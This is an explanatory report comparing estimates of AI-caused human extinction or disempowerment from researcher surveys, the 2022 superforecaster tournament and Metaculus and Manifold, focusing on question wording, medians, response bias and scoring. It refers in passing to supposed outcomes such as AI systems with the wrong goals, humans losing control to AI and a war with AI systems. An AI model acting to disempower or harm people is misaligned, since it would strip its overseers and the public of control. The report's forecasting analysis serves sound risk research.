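# AI extinction forecasts compared: Metaculus and Manifold, surveys of AI researchers, and superforecaster tournaments

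## Who is asked, and what they are asked about

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity, or end people's control over their own future, come from three sources. Survey teams contact people who publish machine learning research. Tournament organisers recruit a limited number of forecasters and have them argue for months. Websites, mainly Metaculus and Manifold, let anybody with an account post a forecast or place a bet.

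In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster (a person picked for accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. The median AI expert gave it 3%, according to Rose Hadshar's account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The next round of the same survey produced 10%, as covered in Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, written by the user jzima in 2017, covers extinction from any cause and stood at 1% in November 2025. Taken at face value, that is a third of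 the probability the tournament's AI experts gave to extinction from AI alone.

This spread reflects both real disagreement and differences in who was asked, what they were asked, and under what rules.

### How each exercise collects its answers

A one-off survey reaches many people and asks little of each. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gathered the names of everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), reached 18,459 working email addresses, and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Every respondent could claim the same $50 or have it go to charity, and the payment did not depend on the accuracy of their answers. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would not be the most likely to click. Respondents answered alone through a private link, and each saw a random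 selection of the questions, with at most one of the three versions of the extinction question. The survey closed after about two weeks. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each round starts from a fresh list of authors, so a shift between rounds does not show that the same people changed their minds.

Forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) took its main question almost word for word from Grace's survey and put it to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. The main reason is probably that the audience had chosen to attend an event on the topic. But the question also included an extra parenthetical, respondents answered in ranges,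 and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

A structured tournament involves far fewer people and requires much more work from each. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, who worked in teams through four stages of deliberation from June to October. They wrote out their reasons, read other people's, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly. Nobody could ever be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction. For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Persuasive written reasons could win prizes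 too. The scoring for long-run questions thus rewarded predicting other participants' forecasts, which is at best a proxy for predicting the future. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that even a payment in 2100 would not have helped much, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for favouring a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3%.

Anyone who signs up can forecast on Metaculus or Manifold. The Metaculus extinction question opened in November 2017 and closes on 2 January 2100. By November 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast on it and left 374 comments. Forecasters can see the crowd's current figure, called the community prediction, and can revise their own forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus computes the community prediction from its users' forecasts and rewards accuracy with points. Manifold is a market where users buy and sell positions in play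 money, and the market price is the probability at which the question currently trades. A Manifold user can therefore gain by buying or selling before the crowd moves the price the same way, without waiting for the event.

Platform users and tournament participants see other people's views before settling on their own, but survey respondents do not. Depending on who the other people are, this can improve a forecast or merely pull it towards the crowd. In the tournament it did surprisingly little of either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both camps about where they had started.

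### Superforecasters and domain experts

The term "superforecaster" comes from a contest in predicting geopolitical events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. According to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*, its superforecasters beat the experts four years running. They had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they were good with probabilities and willing to revise their forecasts. Their record, though, covers questions with a much shorter range than a forecast for 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* refers to "short time horizons", and a reader of the full report put these at zero to two years in a comment on the announcement.

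The tournament's organisers recruited domain experts for their knowledge of a particular risk. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third broke ties. About 30 of the domain experts were AI experts. They are a different population from the thousands of researchers in Grace's survey, and not all of them trained neural networks. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who worries about AI more than most of his peers do, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. A headline about "what AI experts think" may therefore refer to about 30 people who debated over a summer or to well over a thousand who filled in a questionnaire.

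### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

In the tournament, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would meet that threshold, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed perhaps a fifth of the world's population but took decades.

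Near-extinction means that the human population falls by at least 95%. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, more than now live in the United States.

Extinction means that no humans are left or, under the tournament's rules, fewer than 5,000. This is far more extreme than near-extinction, and several tournament teams cited the difference when they argued for low probabilities. One team observed that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number perhaps ten thousand, twice the threshold, so an AI would have to seek these people out to cause extinction.

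The researcher surveys use a broader category, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, which could happen without anyone dying.

For anyone whose beliefs are consistent, these definitions fix an order:

P(extinction) ≤ P(near-extinction) ≤ P(AI catastrophe)

P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment)

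Every extinction is also a near-extinction, and nearly every near-extinction is also a catastrophe. The exception would be a population that shrank slowly through falling births, without ever losing 10% within five years. Catastrophe and disempowerment can each happen without the other. A war with AI systems could kill a billion people and still end in human victory, which would be a catastrophe without disempowerment. Humans could also lose control to AI without anyone being killed.

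A lower figure for a narrower event does not imply disagreement. The same superforecasters gave AI extinction 0.38% and AI catastrophe 2.13%. On Metaculus, the same page showed 1% for extinction from any cause and 35% for a population fall of at least 10% within five years. The tournament experts' 3% and the survey's 5% could likewise reflect the same view. A person who gives extinction 3%, and a further 2% to a future in which humans survive but are disempowered, would answer 3% in the tournament and 5% in the survey.

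Groups can answer related questions inconsistently. Grace and colleagues asked one random set of respondents about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and another set about human inability to control advanced AI causing it. The second question is narrower, since loss of control is one way AI advances could cause that outcome, yet its median answer was 10%, against 5% for the first. Mentioning a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Because wording alone doubled the median here, it could also explain a twofold gap between two different sources.

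Causes and dates can also be wider or narrower. Extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI, so a consistent forecaster who gives extinction from any cause a 1% chance can give extinction from AI at most 1%. Similarly, extinction by 2100 includes extinction by 2050. This report calls the date by which the event must happen to count the horizon. Grace's main question has no horizon. A version limited to the next 100 years had the same median of 5% and a slightly lower mean, which suggests that most respondents were thinking of this century anyway.

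### Medians, means and ratios

Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, a little over 19%. The 80% answer contributes 16 of those percentage points. If that person had answered 20% instead, the mean would drop to about 7% and the median would still be 5%. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the answers falls, so the median is the 50th percentile. In this group, 1% and 10% are the 25th and 75th percentiles.

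Real answers about AI risk are similarly lopsided. In the 2023 survey, the main extinction-or-disempowerment question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could report either number as what AI researchers believe without saying anything false. The median is the better guide to the typical respondent, but the mean also reflects the views of a very worried minority, which may matter to somebody deciding how seriously to take the risk. It is a mistake to treat the gap between one group's mean and another group's median as a difference of opinion. The tournament figures quoted above are medians, so the survey medians are the right comparison.

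For most purposes, the ratio between two small probabilities matters more than the difference, because expected losses grow in proportion to the probability. A forecast of 3% is only 2.6 percentage points above one of 0.38%, but it is nearly eight times as high, or about 1 in 33 against 1 in 260. Across 8 billion people, 0.38% comes to about 30 million expected deaths and 3% to 240 million, so somebody who believes the higher number has reason to spend eight times as much on removing the risk.

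Whether the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI catastrophe or AI extinction depends on whether their forecasts are compared by difference or by ratio. For catastrophe by 2100, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.13%. That gap of 9.9 percentage points is much larger than the 2.6-point gap on extinction, but the ratio is smaller, at under six to one.

Ratios between forecasts are less informative when the probabilities are very small. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200, but it is hard to believe that anyone can tell a risk of 0.0001% from one of 0.001%. Estimates of such small risks also depend heavily on the format of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the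 researchers asked, with much lower estimates from those who first saw example odds for rare events. Grace's team thought that AI researchers might be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training, but did not rule out the effect.

### The claim about platform crowds

People who compare these sources often say that superforecasters give the lowest probabilities, experts the highest, and platform crowds something in between. Hadshar's table, which lists Metaculus figures next to the tournament's, shows this pattern. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the Metaculus figure was 3.99%, compared with 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. For extinction, it was 1.9%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

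The catastrophe figures share a definition, but the extinction figures do not. According to a footnote to the extinction rows, the Metaculus event is a fall of more than 95% in the population, which is near-extinction, while the tournament's participants were forecasting fewer than 5,000 survivors. A fair test of the claim would compare medians from about the same date for the same outcome, cause and time horizon.

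## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Most claims about what "AI researchers" think of extinction come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace runs at the research group AI Impacts. The claim that experts worry more than forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold is probably based on the survey's medians of 5% and 10%, or on the much smaller group of AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

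### Four rounds

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and covered extinction only indirectly. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. They then divided 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst category was 5%, and it was the same when the question was repeated in 2022 and 2023.

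In 2022 the team wrote to about 4,271 people, a random half of those who had published at the two conferences the year before. The other half were assigned to a different survey. The team received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. This round also asked about extinction directly, in two versions, each given to only a fraction of the sample. The medians for extinction or disempowerment therefore come from 149 people for one wording and 162 for the other.

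The 2023 round drew its 2,778 respondents from six venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, so adding venues probably did not change the result much.

The team collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (10%) replied. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

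### Three ways of asking

All three direct questions begin "What probability do you put on", then name a cause, then use the survey's standard phrase about extinction or disempowerment. In the general question, the cause is "future AI advances" and there is no time limit. The 100-year question, new in 2023, is the same but adds "within the next 100 years" at the end. The loss-of-control question also has no time limit, but its cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

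In 2023 the random assignment gave about half the respondents the general question and about a quarter each of the others.

| Question | Time limit | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Answers, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 5% | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Loss of control | None | 10% | 10% | 661 | 51% |
| 100-year | 100 years | Not asked | 5% | 655 | 41% |

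The three groups add up to 2,637 people, 95% of everyone who took part, though some readers have taken the split sample to mean that most respondents skipped the subject. Because the same kinds of people answered each version, a difference between two rows of the table must come from the wording or from chance.

AI Impacts also uses the two narrower questions to support the broad claim. It argues that if the median is 5% or more even with a time limit or a single route to disaster, the group as a whole puts the overall risk at 5% or more. This reasoning is sound if people's answers are consistent.

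The medians hide wide disagreement. Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, which resulted in an estimate of 10%. According to Kauk, the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, so their estimate should not be counted as independent of the researchers' answers.

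### The loss-of-control anomaly

The loss-of-control question is narrower than the general one, yet its median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. No respondent answered both questions, but random assignment should have produced two groups with similar beliefs. If those beliefs were consistent, the general question's median would have been at least as high as the loss-of-control median.

Much of the gap comes from respondents answering in round numbers. Few people give a small probability as 7% or 8%, so answers bunch at 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when the share of people answering at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question, which had a median of 5%, and 51% for the question about loss of control, which had a median of 10%. (One sentence in the journal version has "greater than 10%" instead of "at least". That cannot be right,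 because the median for loss of control would then have been above 10%.)

On the 100-year question, the share was 41%, six points below the general question, but the median was the same. The other gap in share was smaller, yet one median was double the other.

With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten, so one could reasonably attribute the gap in the 2023 figures alone to chance. But the 2022 round showed the same pattern in a different set of people, which makes a small real effect of the wording more likely. Naming a mechanism may have made extinction more vivid, or some people may have misread the question. A hurried reader could take the loss-of-control question to mean how likely extinction would be once humans had lost control, and the answer to that should be higher than the answer to either real question.

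General inattention is a weaker explanation. Some respondents were certainly careless or confused. Of the 2,752 people who answered questions about when AI would reach various milestones, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the dates got later, which is impossible. But random assignment should spread careless people evenly over the versions. They would add noise to all the results without pushing one median above another, unless something about the loss-of-control question in particular causes them to make mistakes.

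### Did researchers' estimates double?

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% in the latest round looks less dramatic for the same reason. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The mean rose by about two percentage points, from 16.2% in 2023, while the median doubled. For the three versions pooled, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same figures, rounded. The figures for this round come from the press, but they are consistent with each other. If 51% of respondents answer 10% or more, the median is at least 10%, and 1,489 is 94% of the 1,580 people in the analysis, close to the completion rate of the year before.

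Pooling the 2023 answers in the same way puts about 46.5% of respondents at 10% or more, a rise of four or five percentage points. Chance would not easily produce a rise that large, assuming the team assigned the three versions in similar proportions. The rise probably reflects some real growth in concern, or a change in who replied as the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, but it does not mean that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

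An earlier change was larger but attracted no headlines because the median did not change. On the long-run question, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

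### Whether the worried were likelier to reply

Only 15% of the researchers invited responded to the survey, and the other 85% might hold different views. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader posting as lilly objected that researchers who are not concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had.

In her published replies, Katja Grace first compares the response rate with those of other surveys. A review of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but larger mailings get lower rates, and the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with similar recruitment and about one and a half times as many respondents, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons support the team's competence but do little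 to support the result, since a typical response rate can still produce a skewed sample.

There is better evidence on dropping out. If unconcerned researchers objected to the subject, some of them should have quit when they reached it, but 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts considers a deliberately pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% of people never finished and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. Correcting for the first group would move the median to the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, and correcting for both would move it to the answer at the 45th. Both answers are still 5%. Another 492 people, 15% of all who opened the survey, answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

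To assess the remaining group, people who never clicked through to the survey, the journal version uses public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant association with forecasts about high-level machine intelligence, and the associations that did appear did not all support the critics' case. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their under-representation may push the risk figures up slightly. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their under-representation pushes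 the figures down.

None of this measures the opinions of non-respondents, and it would take less bias to change the headline result than the dispute would lead one to expect. On the long-run question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If people with such views were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about half of those invited, and the true median would be close to falling below 5%. Grace argues that "massive bias" is implausible, which seems right, but this smaller bias is roughly the size of the gaps in response rate that her team found between demographic groups.

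Grace's best reply partly answers the objection that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", some of whom could not remember thinking about it at all, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, which cannot be explained by committed worriers being keener to respond. People with a vaguer unease could still have been more likely to take part, but the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so they would have had little reason to pick this email over any other. The logos on the 2022 invitations also made no clear difference to response rates, although Grace admits that she was not running a careful experiment.

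In 2024 the team invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Out of many thousands, twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems. Twelve answers are too few to draw conclusions from. Grace suggests a stronger test, which would be to pay a random subset far more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents give different answers.

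Another complaint is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the research. AI Impacts answers that much of the funding went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce bias to please a donor. The team also registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and has made the anonymised data public, which is perhaps more reassuring.

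### What a 5% answer means

The complaint that the survey frames the subject in a loaded way applies more to the headlines than to the questionnaire. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how, in January 2024, many news stories about the 2023 results reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. None of the questions was about extinction alone. Each one combined extinction with permanent disempowerment or used it as an example of something extremely bad. Grace concedes that the share of the 5% that refers to literal extinction is unknown and may be low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. She chose the broader category to capture any outcome that amounted to the end of humanity, including ones with survivors. That aim is sensible, but it means the survey has no figure for extinction alone.

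The critics' objection to the order of the questions is weaker. The direct extinction questions came at the end, and half the respondents had considered misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before they saw the word "extinction", even as an example.

The format of the direct questions probably does affect the answers. The long-run question has a broader worst-outcome category and requires people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, both of which should raise the answers. Yet its mean in 2023 was only 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. Everyone who took the survey received the long-run question, so the two means don't come from separate groups of people. One likely reason for the gap is that the long-run question makes people divide 100% among five outcomes, so raising the probability of disaster means lowering that of another outcome, whereas the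 general question covers only disaster.

Nor did anybody spend long on it. The team estimated that the whole survey would take a median of 16 minutes, and few respondents had studied the subject beforehand. Their forecasts about AI's progress show how loosely such answers can hang together. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is very hard to defend. (By December 2024 the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, and the gap was still 56 years.)

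A more specific objection is that people who rarely handle probabilities write "5%" when they mean "almost certainly not". Grace replies that somebody who means one in a million and wants a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is also unclear what answers of 10% or 50% would mean. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures, although careful thought might have been expected to lower a confused 5%. These are good arguments against treating the median as noise around zero, but they do not show that it is precise, and Grace and colleagues do not claim that it is. They warn that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

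A median extinction estimate of 5% or 10% is compatible with researchers worrying more about nearer problems. In the December 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Yet Portfolio reports that false information was the scenario most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, at 83%, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals and 43% for AI-caused catastrophe. The thirty-year limit may partly explain the difference, since the general extinction question has no time limit. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question.

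### Other researchers, other numbers

A 2019 survey of the same population produced a lower figure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung et al., 2022) reports responses from 524 of the 2,652 researchers contacted, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Grace and colleagues give the survey's median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as 2%, compared with 5% in their own 2016 and 2022 surveys.

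The sample seems unlikely to explain the difference between the medians of 2% and 5%. Both teams surveyed authors from the same venues, the category had the same wording, and the response rate of 20% was in the usual range for these surveys. Opinion may have dipped in 2019 and recovered, or something else in the questionnaire may have lowered the estimates. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because 2% and 5% are both common round answers and a modest shift among respondents could move the median from one to the other. Even before other kinds of experts are considered, surveys of authors at these conferences have given medians of 2%, 5% and 10% for roughly similar outcomes.

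Surveys that ask for agreement rather than a probability are harder to compare with forecasts. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked people who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed, but someone could call such a catastrophe plausible whether they gave it a probability of 2% or 40%. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. A professor could be optimistic and still give catastrophe a 10% chance. Among Grace's respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

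Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a newer and much smaller poll, which the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. All 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, and 9.7% of them expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. This figure is a share of respondents, whereas the 10% from AI Impacts is the median probability that respondents gave. The two are not comparable, because someone who gives disaster a 10% chance does not expect it. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% also said it was very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further 33.3% said it was somewhat plausible.

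Surveying people who work on AI safety and existential risk changes the results far more than any of these differences in wording. In February, before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in those fields, a survey asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The closest equivalent among ordinary AI researchers, the 100-year question of 2023, had a median of 5%. AI progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the two surveys, but ordinary researchers' median on the general question had reached only 10% by the end of 2024.

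Some current and former employees of AI companies give even higher estimates. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve of them, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

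Self-selection could explain these figures, since people who think AI might kill everyone are the ones who go to work on preventing it. But they have also spent years studying the arguments, which a sceptical conference author may never have encountered. The AI Impacts survey shows a milder form of the same pattern among researchers in general, with those who had thought more about the risks of AI giving higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or high estimates may lead people to think about it, and a survey that questions each person only once cannot distinguish the two. Doing so would require recording the estimates of researchers who did not choose the subject, before and after they studied it.

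## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded participants' forecasts before and after months of argument, which the surveys of researchers have not done. The median superforecaster's probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. If studying the case for AI risk generally raised people's estimates, those of the superforecasters, who had made their names in geopolitics, should have gone up. These figures come from Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

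### Four stages

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction, so there must have been more than 80 of them.)

In the first stage, participants answered without seeing anyone else's forecasts. Everyone had to forecast the main risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and Karger recalls about three pages defining an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

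In the second stage, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts on all the different risks. They discussed their reasons and could revise their forecasts. For the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both superforecasters and experts. In the fourth, participants looked at the other teams' conclusions and could revise their forecasts one last time. Their written explanations and discussions came to more than five million words.

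The superforecasters and experts did not meet until after the second stage, so the experts' arguments cannot explain why a superforecaster changed a forecast during that stage. News could have changed anyone's forecast at any stage.

### What the organisers paid for

The recruitment notice asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. McCluskey's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), an account by one of the superforecasters, reports that the organisers used a fairly standard accuracy score for questions that settle by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, those questions can also be used to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term existential risk.

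The organisers could not use the same kind of score for 2100. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% gets about 0.00001, on a scale that goes up to 1. Hardly anybody would work harder for such a small difference. And because nobody could collect after extinction, a participant who cared only about the money would do best to answer zero.

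The cash prizes for persuasive writing went to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. McCluskey believed that the reciprocal scoring of long-range questions compared people's answers only with those of participants they had not interacted with, which would have stopped a team from agreeing on a number to score well. He still thought it encouraged groupthink, because a forecaster gains nothing from evidence that others will find hard to articulate or check. He also thought the incentives were weak enough that either a sincere wish to be accurate or dogmatism might have outweighed them.

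McCluskey was attracted by an incentive that nobody had offered. If somebody rescored the forecasts in 2050 and he came in the top tenth, he would be one of perhaps a dozen people in the world with a proven record of forecasting 28 years ahead. He could imagine that record being valuable enough for someone to revive him from cryonic suspension.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues add in their journal article that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts. Being better at predicting the opinions of 168 other people does not mean that the less worried participants were better judges of the risk itself. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do, and in a group where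 low estimates are common, that assumption is more accurate for someone whose own estimate is low.

### The forecasts

All figures in the table are medians. "Experts" means only the AI experts in the four rows on AI, and the experts from all the risk areas combined in the two rows on any cause.

| Event and horizon | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
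| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

People sometimes quote the last row as a forecast about AI. Karger himself does so at one point in the interview, after giving the correct figures.

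The two groups disagreed more about the size of the danger than about its timing. The experts' median forecasts imply an average risk of an AI catastrophe of about 0.23 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.14 points a year from 2050 to 2100, compared with 0.036 and 0.028 for the superforecasters. These rates are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, and different people may be in the middle at different dates. Both groups apparently thought the yearly risk would be highest from 2030 to 2050 and then fall somewhat.

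Superforecasters and AI experts also had fairly similar views on whether an AI catastrophe would cause human extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, so both seem to have expected most AI catastrophes to leave far more than 5,000 survivors. Most of the eightfold difference in their extinction forecasts therefore comes from their different estimates of how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity.

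AI was the largest single source of extinction risk for both groups. It accounted for over a third of the superforecasters' total extinction risk (0.38% out of 1%), but under a quarter of their total catastrophe risk (2.13% out of 9%). Other disasters can kill a billion people, but participants found it harder to see how they would kill nearly everyone.

### Three kinds of expert

AI experts were a minority of the experts. Of the 159 people who answered the question about AI extinction, 27 were AI experts and 44 were other experts, by McCluskey's count from the full report. The other experts either specialised in a different risk, such as nuclear war or pandemics, or studied threats to humanity as a whole (the general existential-risk experts). The experts' medians for AI in the table come from the 27 AI experts and shouldn't be taken as the views of all 80 experts.

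During the debate, AI experts on the whole moved towards the superforecasters, but McCluskey noticed no clear pattern among the general existential-risk experts. Some moved towards the average and others towards greater concern.

With 27 people, the median can move noticeably if a few forecasters near the middle change their answers. The organisers published 95% confidence intervals, and one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement calculated their widths for extinction from any cause by 2100. The upper end was twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for specialists, and five times for general existential-risk experts. The reader found these ranges surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject.

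The intervals measure how precisely the group's median is estimated, and they are a poor guide to how much its members disagree. Many forecasters probably gave the same round number near the middle, as happened in the researcher surveys, which would make the intervals narrow.

Some individual forecasts were very far from the median. On extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, the median was 0.004% for domain experts and almost the same for superforecasters. McCluskey began at 0.01%. Someone then pointed out that an alien invasion might count, and after a long delay the organisers confirmed that it would. McCluskey raised his forecast to 2%, about 500 times the median. He worried that some sort of alien police force within ten light years might become nervous about human plans to colonise other star systems. Few participants took the idea seriously, and those who did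 largely disagreed about how to model it.

### Agreement about progress, disagreement about consequences

Superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later than AI experts did, but this explains only a small part of why they were less worried. Asked when an AI system would meet a long list of demanding requirements, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 and AI experts 2046. For the year by which AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, they gave 2050 and 2038. The two groups' forecasts differed little or not at all on three tests of AI performance in 2030, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

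After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in every area, existed by 2070. Their median forecast rose from 0.38% to 1%, which was still only a third of the probability that AI experts gave without assuming AGI by 2070.

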